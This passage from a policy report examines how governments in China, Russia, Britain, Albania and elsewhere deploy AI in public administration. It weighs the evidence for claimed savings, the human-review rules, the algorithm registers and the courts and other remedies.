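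The executive will write most of the law's detail. On 27 November 2026 the digital ministry put a package of secondary rules out for public comment, Interfax reported. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test each model for compliance with the law and with the "cultural context". The ministry would then check the documents and consult the security agencies, and a government commission would decide whether to approve the model. The ministry expects to publish the register of approved models. Unlike the Dutch and Canadian registers, it would not show which agencies use the models or for what.

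The main provisions take effect on 1 March 2027. Some limits on automation may still return through a separate measure, since Putin asked in his November speech for a list of actions that AI agents may not carry out without human control, according to Эксперт's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*. The presidential commission that coordinates the introduction of AI will also prepare the new strategy and the national plan.

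## China: AI in local government and control from above

Like Russia, China sets its AI targets at the top but leaves cities and districts to build most of the systems officials use. Most correction also comes from above, through higher levels of government and the Communist Party's discipline bodies.

### What the centre wants

The main policy is "AI Plus", an August 2025 opinion in which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), called for AI in six fields, from science to governance. It sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It sets no numerical target for governance, calling only for AI's role there to be "significantly enhanced" by 2027.

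The opinion promises services that identify people's needs precisely, plan ahead for them and handle the paperwork from start to finish. The same chapter also calls for AI in policing, early warning of threats to public order and "maintaining and shaping national security". Provinces and large cities then write their own versions. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government (2026) adopted the 90% target for 2030 in a plan issued on 31 July.

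Local officials stress a more practical reason for using AI, to relieve "grassroots" staff, who write reports and answer complaints in districts, street offices and villages. Li Xiaoming, a data official in Shenzhen's Futian district, told Chen (2026), in *AI assists smart governance in Futian*, that the main purpose was to free front-line staff from long, tedious tasks.

### DeepSeek reaches the local offices

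Chinese governments used large language models before 2025. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 that provinces and cities had deployed. The American research centre that translated the report noted that many of these governments focused on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early, and inferred that the models strengthen state surveillance. The inference is plausible, but a list of deployments is not evidence of how well the models work.

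In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model with open weights, so authorities could run it on their own servers and keep their files there. Within about two months, Beijing and provincial authorities in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Liaoning and Jiangxi were adopting DeepSeek's models, according to *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025). Deployment can cost millions of yuan, which is a lot for a poor county.

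Many of the first uses were on the 12345 hotlines, which take residents' questions and complaints. In Liaoning, staff used to assign complaints to departments by hand, with about 85% accuracy. The hotline's technical head told Ma that DeepSeek had raised accuracy to over 95%.

Shenzhen also put an assistant named Shen Xiao i in its public services app. *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (Legislative Council Secretariat of Hong Kong, 2025) reports that the assistant draws on more than 90,000 policy documents and 680,000 questions and answers, and was nearly 90% accurate in tests. If that rate holds in use, about one answer in ten is wrong, and residents have no easy way to tell which.

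### Futian's 70 "digital employees"

Futian introduced 70 "AI digital employees" in February 2025. Li describes each one as simply an account on the district's system. They cover 240 tasks across 35 offices, including correcting document formatting, sorting complaints and screening companies the district might attract.

The most consequential task in the published accounts is drafting labour arbitration awards. *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* (2025) describes the case of Mr Hu, who broke his leg at work and disputed his compensation. Staff uploaded the hearing record, the assessment of his injury and the official finding that it was work-related. The software looked up the rules and extracted the main elements of the case, including the amount of compensation. Staff checked and adjusted these figures, and the software produced the award. The process took under four minutes instead of half a day.

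Futian's figures sound precise:

| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting document format | Over 95% accurate; review time down 90% |
| Errors in document processing | Below 5% |
| Sending complaints to the right office | 95% accurate, up from 70% |
| Assigning tasks across departments | 80% more efficient; 25% more finished on time |

The figure for complaints is the most useful. Out of 1,000 complaints, the number sent to the wrong office would fall from 300 to 50. The error rate for documents seems to restate the 95% accuracy in formatting, so it would not measure whether the contents, such as the amount of compensation, are correct. The district reported all these figures itself and has given no error rate for arbitration awards.

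Futian's rules of September 2024, reportedly the first of their kind in China, bar AI software from deciding anything independently. Its output takes effect only after its "human guardian", an official named by the office that uses it, has confirmed it. Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's data bureau, said the guardian is accountable for everything the software does (Wang, 2025, *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*).

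The guardian rule makes it hard for an office to blame the software, as Indian officials in effect did when they cited a wrong car record to refuse a ration card. Its weakness is that officials can approve a finished draft without reading the file, whereas they had to read it when they spent half a day writing the award themselves. Zhan Jianfeng, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that human review is essential because a model can invent content and cannot bear responsibility. The rule identifies who is responsible but, as reported, sets no minimum for the review. Mr Hu has a remedy outside the district, because a worker who disputes an award can generally sue within 15 days.

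When the district consulted residents on the draft rules, a Mr Li asked whether service would get worse. Futian's human resources bureau replied that offices would have to assess the software regularly and use the results to decide whether to keep it. Publishing those assessments would be the simplest way to support the figures in the table.

In March 2026 Futian launched a new version based on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. For a change to a health permit, it downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes, whereas a manual check could take a working day. That same month the central government warned agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, which cites Bloomberg. Futian's supplier said its version ran securely inside the government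 network. The timing suggests that a district can adopt AI tools faster than higher authorities can write rules for them.

### The guidelines of October 2025

The centre's first general instructions came eight months after Futian's launch, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the internet regulator issued jointly with the state planning commission. They list 13 uses in four groups:

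- **Public services:** answering questions, helping with applications, and matching people and firms to policies that benefit them
- **Social governance:** analysing camera and sensor footage, assisting law enforcement, and predicting market risks
- **Office work:** drafting documents, finding information and assigning tasks
- **Decision support:** disaster warnings, emergency response, evaluating policies and reviewing projects

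Agencies must keep the model in a "supportive" role. They have to display a warning about its limits, label what it generates, keep logs and test it before launch. To prevent invented answers, they may use manual review, automatic filters or a comparison between several models, depending on the task. The guidelines do not require a person to check every answer and are less strict than Futian's guardian rule.

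The secrecy rules are firmer and require agencies to install safeguards that stop staff from typing state secrets, internal "work secrets" or sensitive information into a model that is not cleared for them. Agencies must also guard against harmless pieces of data revealing a secret when combined. The guidelines give citizens some protection by mentioning personal data, but they contain no instructions for applicants on how to find out whether a model assessed their file or how to object.

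The guidelines warn against waste in response to the rush of early 2025. Under the heading "digital formalism", they tell agencies not to chase novelty, build duplicate systems, force staff to use a tool or repeatedly ask people for the same data. Counties and lower levels should in principle use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Sharing models would save money and give poorer counties better software, but it would also spread a model's errors more widely.

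The guidelines are, by their own description, mainly an orientation and a reference, and they set no penalties. The definition of the tools is also shifting. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University (2025), in *政务智能体发展研究报告*, define a government agent as a system that can decide independently and carry out tasks, and report that such agents are moving from trials to wider use. That independence is hard to reconcile with a supportive role.

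### Cameras as evidence

Binding law goes further for cameras. Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which parliament revised in January 2021 and which took effect that July, governs penalties that rest on automatic monitoring equipment:

1. Before using the equipment, the authority must put it through a legal and a technical review, to make sure that it meets standards, is reasonably placed and is clearly marked.
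2. The authority must publish the location.
3. It must check that each record is true, clear, complete and accurate. A record that nobody has checked, or that fails the check, cannot serve as evidence.
4. It must promptly tell the person what they are accused of, make it easy for them to look up the record and respond, and not restrict their right to do so.

Russian police, by contrast, can issue a camera fine without hearing from the owner first.

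A dispute broke out in the southern city of Foshan before the new article took effect. At a fork on the Guangzhou–Taishan expressway, a camera caught drivers who crossed a solid line to change lanes, for which the usual penalty is 200 yuan (about US$30) and three licence points. In April 2021 people shared a commercial app's count of 624,149 violations there and estimated the fines at more than 120 million yuan. China Daily (2021) reported that a drone video showed 27 vehicles breaking the rules in three minutes.

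In a statement that 环球网 (2021) published on 12 April, the police gave a much lower count of 184,373 violations between 18 March 2020 and 1 April 2021. At 200 yuan each, the fines would total about 37 million yuan. The violations equal about 1% of the roughly 19 million vehicles that pass the fork in one direction each year, but the camera still caught almost 500 vehicles a day.

Reporters from the state news agency Xinhua found no road markings before the fork telling drivers to change lanes early (鲁, 刘 and 毛, 2021). A lorry driver explained that lorries had to keep to the two right-hand lanes, so anyone heading for Jiangmen who had not moved over several hundred metres earlier was bound to cross the solid line. The reporters also found that cameras in several other places appeared to be used more to raise revenue than to improve safety.

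The police answered that all fines go to the treasury, and that accidents on the stretch had fallen from 85 to 39 in a year and injuries from 13 to 3. The fall in accidents is large, but it is weak evidence that the camera worked, because the figures cover one stretch of road over two years that included the start of the pandemic. The fall also does not justify fining people for a mistake that the road layout made hard to avoid.

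The province sent a team to investigate, and the road's owner began adding a dashed section to the line, signs up to three kilometres ahead and an earlier point for lorries to change lanes. Global Times' *Traffic police to rectify fines for drivers over improper highway road signs* reported that the police would also correct fines. The public outcry forced these changes within a few days, whereas drivers had achieved less in a year of paying separate fines, each too small to be worth a lawsuit.

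It is unclear whether Article 41 would have prevented the dispute. The police said that they had registered and announced the camera in advance and that the signs met the national standard, so a review of the documents might well have approved it. The requirement that equipment be "reasonably placed" would at least have given drivers a legal argument.

The right to respond can also be limited in practice. In a case before the Guangzhou Municipal People's Government (2024), a driver said he had objected to a camera record through the police app because the image showed neither the place nor his car clearly. The app returned a rejection the same day, and he could not reach a person on the hotline. He said he had to accept and pay the fine to get the formal decision he needed to appeal. This is one man's account, but Article 41 was supposed to remove the obstacle he describes.

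### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' online deposits. That June, depositors from across the country planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. China was still using health codes, phone apps that showed a person's Covid risk in green, yellow or red. People with a red code could not board trains or enter public buildings and faced quarantine. Depositors who scanned a Zhengzhou venue code found that their health codes had turned red, although they had no link to an outbreak.

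The city's discipline inspection commission, the party body that investigates officials, reported on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code on arriving in the city, and 871 had scanned one from elsewhere, using images that other people sent them.

The commission named five people. Feng Xianbin, a senior official of the party committee that oversees the city's police and courts, and his deputy in the Covid command, Zhang Linlin, had decided on the red codes without authorisation. Feng lost his party and government posts, and Zhang received a serious party warning and a demotion. The other three, who had carried out the order, received demerits. They included a manager at the city's data company.

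In Zhengzhou, people with the power to override the software used that power to stop a protest. The software did not misjudge anyone, and the harm came from human oversight. A guardian who confirmed each result would not have helped if that guardian took orders from Feng.

The punishment was quick, public and more severe than in many of the other cases. But the commission answered to the city's party leadership as well as to its own superiors, and its finding that Feng and Zhang had acted without authorisation also cleared everyone above them. The disciplinary process gave the depositors no compensation and no ruling on their rights. The National Health Commission said that month that local authorities must change codes only for epidemic control.

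### Who can check an agency

Party discipline and inspections from above are the strongest checks, because they can end an official's career. Hotlines inform these checks, since a run of similar complaints shows superiors where something is wrong. Futian's new AI agent sorts such complaints and suggests causes, which used to take staff up to a month. But hotlines do more to inform the government than to uphold callers' right to an answer.

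People can also ask a higher authority to review a penalty, as the Guangzhou driver did, or sue the agency. Courts can review a particular decision and the lower-level rules behind it, but not party decisions. Ferrari Zumbini found no such suits over automated decisions under the data protection law. If an agency breaks that law, its superior or the data protection authorities can order it to correct the problem and have the responsible officials disciplined. The law sets no fine for the agency itself, whereas the Dutch regulator could fine a minister.

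Since March 2022, companies in China have had to register recommendation software with the internet regulator if it could influence public opinion, and the regulator publishes a list. The 2025 guidelines extend part of this system to government by requiring agencies that offer the public a service based on a large model to file algorithms and undergo a security assessment. A city chatbot would therefore probably have to be filed, but a tool that drafts arbitration awards inside an office would not, because the rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public.

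A list from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Government is the closest thing to a register of government uses. It names the office behind each planned system, describes the system and gives a contact's phone number. One planned tool would identify treatments in medical bills that are unrelated to a work injury, so that the insurance fund does not pay for them. The list seems to be intended for suppliers, since its entries emphasize how easily other cities could reuse the systems and the city pays to open such projects to companies. An injured worker would learn from the list that the tool is planned, but not how to dispute its result.

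### How well control from above works

Scholars disagreed about this kind of control long before local governments adopted language models. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued in 2013 that a one-party state can benefit from tolerating small protests over money, because they show the central government which local officials are causing trouble. Foshan fits his argument well. Drivers complained, the province intervened and the road changed within days. The Dutch data protection authority took more than four years to issue a fine after a tip-off.

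Carl Minzner, a legal scholar, argued in 2009 that control through targets makes local officials hide problems from their superiors. If a city's leaders lose points whenever residents take a complaint to a higher authority, they have a reason to stop those residents from travelling. The Zhengzhou case looks like the same problem with better technology. The central government found out because depositors compared their health codes and the Chinese press reported it, but censors can suppress such reports, and people who are wrongly scored one at a time may never come together. Minzner's argument seems the stronger one for benefits, permits and arbitration, where each mistake affects one household and nobody else can see it.

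Two sets of rules issued in April 2026 do little to change this. One, from ten government bodies, covers ethics reviews for AI. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes it as turning abstract principles into checkable procedures. The earlier version discussed by the Xinmin Evening News (2025) made universities, research institutes, hospitals, companies "and others" responsible for reviewing their own work. It did not name government agencies, though "and others" could include them. Reviewers were to examine fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications, criteria that would also suit a review of Futian's arbitration tool.

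The other rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a person and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. They probably don't cover a city chatbot that explains how to renew a permit, even if the city calls it an employee.

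## Evidence on whether the promised benefits appear

Evidence on the benefits of AI in government typically comes from the agency that runs the system, and no outsider has checked it. Futian district's claim that software cut its document review time by 90% is one example. The United Kingdom allows a better test because it published a forecast of large savings and then three evaluations of one office assistant, each with a different design.

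### The British forecast

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) estimated that "full potential digitisation" could bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains, or 4–7% of public spending. A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), breaks the estimate into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud. Analysts estimated the gains for the civil service and scaled them up to the whole public sector.

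The £36 billion figure depends heavily on how much work counts as routine. Documents obtained by POLITICO put the share at 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, and 48% for executive officers, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. Scaling up from the civil service to the whole public sector adds more doubt, because fewer than one in ten British public employees are civil servants, and a nurse or a refuse collector does a much smaller share of desk work.

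A productivity gain is also different from a saving. Suppose an office employs 1,000 people at £40,000 each and software takes over 10% of their work. The time saved is worth £4 million a year, but the office spends £4 million less only if it employs 100 fewer people. If everyone stays, the gain depends on what they do with the extra hours.

Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told a parliamentary committee that the method behind the £45 billion savings estimate was "perfectly good" but also "a guess" (Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*). The Treasury left the figure out of its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. Asked why, the minister Darren Jones called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025)).

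A newer official estimate separates cost savings from productivity gains. Analysts used a language model to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions. They concluded that AI could yield £1.1 billion a year in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains, or £6.3 billion in total, according to Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*. The estimate covers only AI in the civil service, so it doesn't replace the £45 billion estimate. It suggests that only about a sixth of the gain would reduce spending, but it is still based on job descriptions rather than on how well software does the work.

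The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in June 2026 that the government lacks a detailed, measurable plan for its digital programme, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Rewiring the state* (2026). The committee also questioned whether the evidence supports claims of savings from AI, according to LMC's *parliamentary reports on frailty and the role of technology*.

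### Three trials of one assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and searches a user's files. Twelve government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff in the last three months of 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them each day, in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts used the midpoint of each band except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

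The trial's methodology was too weak to support the estimated saving of 26 minutes, although ministers told parliament that it was "robust" (UK Parliament (2025)). The trial had no comparison group, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without a tool. Keen users were probably also more likely to reply, since only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, while about a fifth of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. Administrative assistants, whose work the government considered the easiest to automate, sent 14 replies. The trial could not establish what staff did with the time they saved.

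The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined the use of 1,000 licences over the same months in more depth. For a week, staff kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot, how long they guessed it would have taken without it, whether they had used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If someone spent 20 minutes generating a picture and then discarded it, the analysts recorded a loss of 20 minutes.

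This correction cut the average gain for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 and turned a gain of 1.5 hours for generating images into a loss of half an hour. The gain for drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

The department also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do set tasks. A second analyst then marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot:

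| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some may have been better at Excel than others. Still, the diary writers believed Copilot saved them time on data analysis, while the people observed were slower with it and made more mistakes, which is a good reason to be wary of the 26-minute figure.

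The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed an improvement. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it, so these findings do not prove that Copilot fails. In the usage logs, licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, slightly more than one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for users to save 26 minutes a day. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but help with an email, the second most common use in the diaries, would not.

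The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026) gives the most careful of the three estimates. It surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without, chosen to match them in grade and business area, and adjusted statistically for other differences, including enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The licences went to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues, so the adjustment may not have removed all the bias. The answers were again self-reported, and nobody measured the staff before the trial. The department gave no licences to front-line Jobcentre staff, so the result does not apply to the people who deal with claimants.

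Comparing staff who won licences in a lottery with those who missed out would have given stronger evidence than any of these designs. The Department for Business and Trade could have done this, because it allocated about 30% of its licences at random to make the participants more representative. It could have compared the two groups on a measure it already records, such as the number of letters answered.

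### Why a hit rate is not enough

Agencies often judge fraud-detection software by its hit rate, the share of flagged cases in which an inspector finds something wrong. The hit rate means little unless the agency also knows how often inspectors would find errors in cases chosen at random. Without that comparison, a model trained on past inspections can seem accurate even if it does no better than random selection.

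Suppose a town has 10,000 benefit claims, half from District A and half from District B, and 10% of the claims in each district are wrong. For years inspectors have mostly visited District A:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong claims | 500 | 500 |
| Claims checked last year | 900 | 100 |
| Errors found | 90 | 10 |

The town trains a model on these records and counts every unchecked claim as correct. The records show 90 errors in District A and 10 in District B, out of 5,000 claims each, so the model rates A as nine times riskier. The town again inspects 900 claims in A and 100 in B, and again finds 90 errors and 10. It can now report that 90% of the errors it found were where the model predicted. Yet 1,000 random inspections would also have found about 100 errors, without making people in District A nine times as likely to be inspected.

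To fix this, the town could choose 200 of its 1,000 checks at random and compare their hit rate with that of the checks the model chose. If inspectors found errors in 30% of the model's cases and 10% of the random ones, the model would be useful. With only 200 random checks, the 10% figure could easily be off by four percentage points, so detecting a small advantage would need a larger sample. Inspectors should also not know which cases the model chose, because they may search those files harder.

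Tax authorities and benefit agencies already run random checks to estimate their total losses. The Department for Work and Pensions reviews a random sample of benefit claims every year, so testing its fraud models the same way should not cost much more.

A 2023 study by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, including researchers at the Treasury, found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The researchers had to estimate race because the IRS does not record it. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The researchers then used the IRS's audits of a random sample of taxpayers to test different ways of choosing whom to audit.

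Simulations based on random audits tested other ways for the IRS to choose which of these claimants to audit. A model that selected for the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black claimants more than others. A model that maximised the hit rate, by avoiding audits that find nothing, tended to lead to more audits of Black claimants. A real programme might turn out differently, but the simulations show that a high hit rate can be the wrong goal even when a model achieves it, because this measure gives many small errors more weight than a few large ones.

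Brazil's procurement tool, Alice, triggered audits in 2023 of contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion, according to the OECD. That figure is the value of the contracts, not of any fraud. The published results also do not show what auditors would have found in contracts chosen at random.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as his cabinet member for public procurement. He promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption. Corruption in public contracts has long hindered Albania's plan to join the European Union.

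Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's services portal, where it helps people find services and obtain documents. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft. Rama said decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step. The government did not explain at the time which decisions Diella would make, what officials would check, or how the government would stop someone from manipulating the software.

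Diella is not legally a minister in the ordinary sense, because Albania's constitution allows only people who could sit in parliament to hold that office. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it works. A bidder who loses a contract can therefore hold a human politician responsible, but may not find an official who can explain the result. The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional.

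In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for AKSHI's director and her deputy, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concern the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions. They matter because the people who control procurement software can influence its results, and because someone can rig a tender before any software evaluates a bid. If an official writes a specification that only one firm can meet, software that applies it correctly will choose that firm.

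Diella's ministerial title and its use in issuing documents are not evidence that corruption in Albania has fallen. The government could look for evidence in the share of tenders with only one bidder, or in the gap between estimated and final prices. It would need those figures from before Diella began making decisions, and from similar tenders that officials still handled themselves.

### Pilots that never grow

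Few governments measure what their AI systems achieve. The OECD found that 10 of 36 countries measure the impact of any AI use, and that count includes estimates made before a system started. Only four countries had measured the effect across a whole sector of government. Yet half of the 36 said that they decided to adopt AI based on evidence of potential savings. The OECD asks what that evidence can be, and whether expectations and pressure drive adoption more than demonstrated value.

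The OECD connects this gap to the many pilots that are unlikely to grow. An agency that never recorded how long the old process took cannot show that the new one is faster, so it cannot justify paying to extend it. Pilots also have advantages that a full service lacks, such as volunteers, extra training and a supplier eager to help. Procurement is a more practical obstacle, since only 21 of the 36 countries give agencies central support for buying AI.

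Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2024 that 37% of the 87 government bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, while 70% were piloting or planning it. A year later, parliament's Public Accounts Committee found few examples of AI adopted at scale and no systematic way to share lessons from pilots. But an abandoned pilot is not always a failure. Amsterdam, for example, stopped its Smart Check pilot because it had measured the results.

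### Benefits other than money

Defenders of these systems can reply that saving money is the wrong test. If a council cuts the wait for a disabled parking permit from six weeks to two days at the same cost, people are better off even though the council has saved no money. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* counts faster service for users as a benefit separate from productivity. The Commons committee also wanted departments to judge technology by its effect on public services.

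The reply is a good one, and some evidence supports it. The OECD reports that Alice cut audit processing time from 400 days to 8, which could let auditors act before the state has paid. In the Department for Business and Trade's trial, neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff, and a user with a hearing disability could follow meetings without constant strain. Those gains may justify some licences even if the average employee saves very little time.

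Speed, access and consistency each need to be measured separately. An agency measuring speed also has to count the decisions that people later get reversed. To measure access, it has to look at who uses the service, since an online assistant may mainly help people who already managed well with the old forms. It can test consistency by entering the same case several times with irrelevant details changed, but it must also check that the answer is right, since Robodebt applied a flawed method consistently.

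Cost matters even when saving money is not the aim. A benefits office that spends £2 million on software to shorten its queue should compare the result with what £2 million of extra staff would have achieved. Such comparisons are harder when a government promises savings first and turns to speed or access only after the savings fail to appear, because it may not have recorded how long people waited before the software was introduced.

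## How well registers, human review, audits and courts have worked

Governments that promise savings from software usually also promise controls, such as a public register, an official who checks the result, an auditor or a right to go to court. Outsiders can test some of these controls more easily than the savings. Anyone can read a register and see what is missing, and researchers can test human review by giving people deliberately bad advice from a machine and counting how often they follow it.

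### What agencies put in registers

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers 14 national lists of government AI and two international collections, one for Europe and one mostly for other parts of the world. Das and Guha also found national lists for Australia, China and India but excluded them because they could not obtain the underlying data. The 16 lists hold 8,368 records on 72 countries. Some systems appear in more than one list, so the total is not a count of distinct systems.

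The lists have different columns, which Das and Guha reduced to 23 comparable fields. All 16 lists name the system and the organisation responsible for it, and 14 include a description and say whether the system is planned, in use or retired. Fields that would help someone object to a decision are rare. Only the French and Dutch lists give the legal basis, only the Dutch and American lists cover risks, and only the French and American lists mention outside evaluations. Das and Guha found a field for appeals only in the American list. The comparison probably understates what British agencies report, because the full British template has headings for both appeals and risks.

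Agencies can also leave fields blank. The American list has 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies fill in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's list has five fields, all of them complete. The average American entry is less complete but still has more fields filled in, about 11 or 12 (21 × 0.55) compared with five.

For a few countries, the researchers could check whether a national list and an international collection described the same systems:

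| Country | Entries in the national list | Entries in the international collection | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| United States | 3,611 | 10 | 1 |

The two British lists together describe 262 different systems, and each list omits about half of them. The true overlap is probably larger than reported, because agencies rename systems and the researchers confirmed a match only when the details clearly fitted. But better matching would be unlikely to raise the number of Dutch matches from 9 to 168.

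The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much AI a government uses. In Colombia's list, 65.5% of the systems are still in development, whereas in Mexico's 97.5% are in operation. Das and Guha therefore suggest examining a register in stages: which bodies and systems it covers, which fields it has, how many of them agencies fill in, and what picture of the government it gives. Most of the gaps in the Canadian and American lists fall under one of these stages, but the stages do not cover accuracy. Amsterdam's completed entry for Smart Check, for example, repeated claims that the city's own pilot had disproved.

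### Voluntary lists and compulsory ones

Germany has no compulsory national register. The nearest equivalent is the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), a federal website launched in January 2025 that authorities can choose to contribute to. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) tested it in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* against a checklist drawn from a national register proposal published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In May 2026 the website listed 115 active systems and 205 that were planned or retired.

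Peljto and colleagues found the website's fields for data protection assessments empty for every system they analysed, with no explanation. They found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German police forces use AI. Citizens can send comments about the website as a whole but not about a particular system. The checklist gives a missing logo the same weight as a missing human rights assessment, so the totals are of little use and the empty fields are more informative. The researchers conclude that the website mainly helps authorities learn from one another.

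*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined policy in 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that only 18%, or about 24, require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems, although 58% have some policy on making AI transparent and explainable. The 18% is the share of countries with a disclosure requirement, though it is sometimes quoted as the share of governments that disclose their systems. Some governments disclose without being required to, and others have a rule that agencies ignore.

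The United Kingdom launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool, in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025, almost a year after ministers announced the requirement, departments had published only 33 records, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Das and Guha counted 133 in mid-2026, which shows that compliance has improved, and these records have almost no blank fields. But the duty comes from government policy, not an act of parliament, and outsiders do not know how many tools departments should have recorded. The small overlap with the European collection suggests that many are missing, although that collection may include tools from councils and hospitals, which have no duty to register.

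### What registers are good for

The best evidence in favour of registers is still the Dutch finding that they make agencies examine their own systems. Nieuwenhuizen (2024), cited by Peljto and colleagues, found that registers made civil servants ask whether a system was justified and lawful, and called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Van Vliet and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in six case studies. An internal list might have the same effect, but officials have a stronger reason to check their answers if they expect journalists to read them.

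Registers also let people examine systems they would not have known to ask about. Without the lists the American government published every year, researchers could not have discovered that agencies had moved 44 uses out of the most sensitive class. But this benefit is for specialists. Nieuwenhuizen also found that Dutch supervisors and campaign groups thought the published information was of limited use. More than half of the municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included a human rights assessment.

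When de Troya and colleagues studied the welfare tool Avola, the city's register recorded only that the city had assessed the tool's effects on human rights and data protection. The researchers obtained the human rights assessment itself, in which the city answered a question about how it measured errors by saying they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". That answer would be far more useful to an ombudsman than the register entry. The researchers also found that the city passes complaints to the caseworker already responsible for the file, who may not be the best person to spot an error in the software.

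De Troya and colleagues therefore side with those who want registers written for specialists, with enough detail to trace a decision through the whole process, including who handles complaints and who corrects the software. The ombudsman staff in their workshops were less keen. They cared more about how a decision affected a person than how the system worked, and one said that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

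A group of campaigners and academics in a UNESCO network has developed a more detailed template, which the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales published. The group reviewed 27 existing registers and similar projects and found little information on monitoring after launch, complaints, or who is accountable when a private company supplies the software (Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini, 2026, *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*). The resulting template has 50 questions, 32 of which the group considers essential. They cover whether the agency tells people that AI is involved, whether the government is allowed to audit the supplier, what harm people have reported, and how people can complain.

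When a government has no register, campaigners can fill in the template themselves. They must then answer "unclear" unless a document supports the answer, and list the most important gaps at the end. This is sensible because it shows readers which questions were asked but could not be answered. The template's weakness is that it takes a lot of work to fill in. If American agencies leave almost half of 21 fields blank, a longer form will not help much unless someone checks the answers.

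### How officials respond to advice from a machine

Officials can fail as a safeguard in at least two ways. They may defer to the software (automation bias), or they may follow its advice when it fits a stereotype and question it otherwise (selective adherence).

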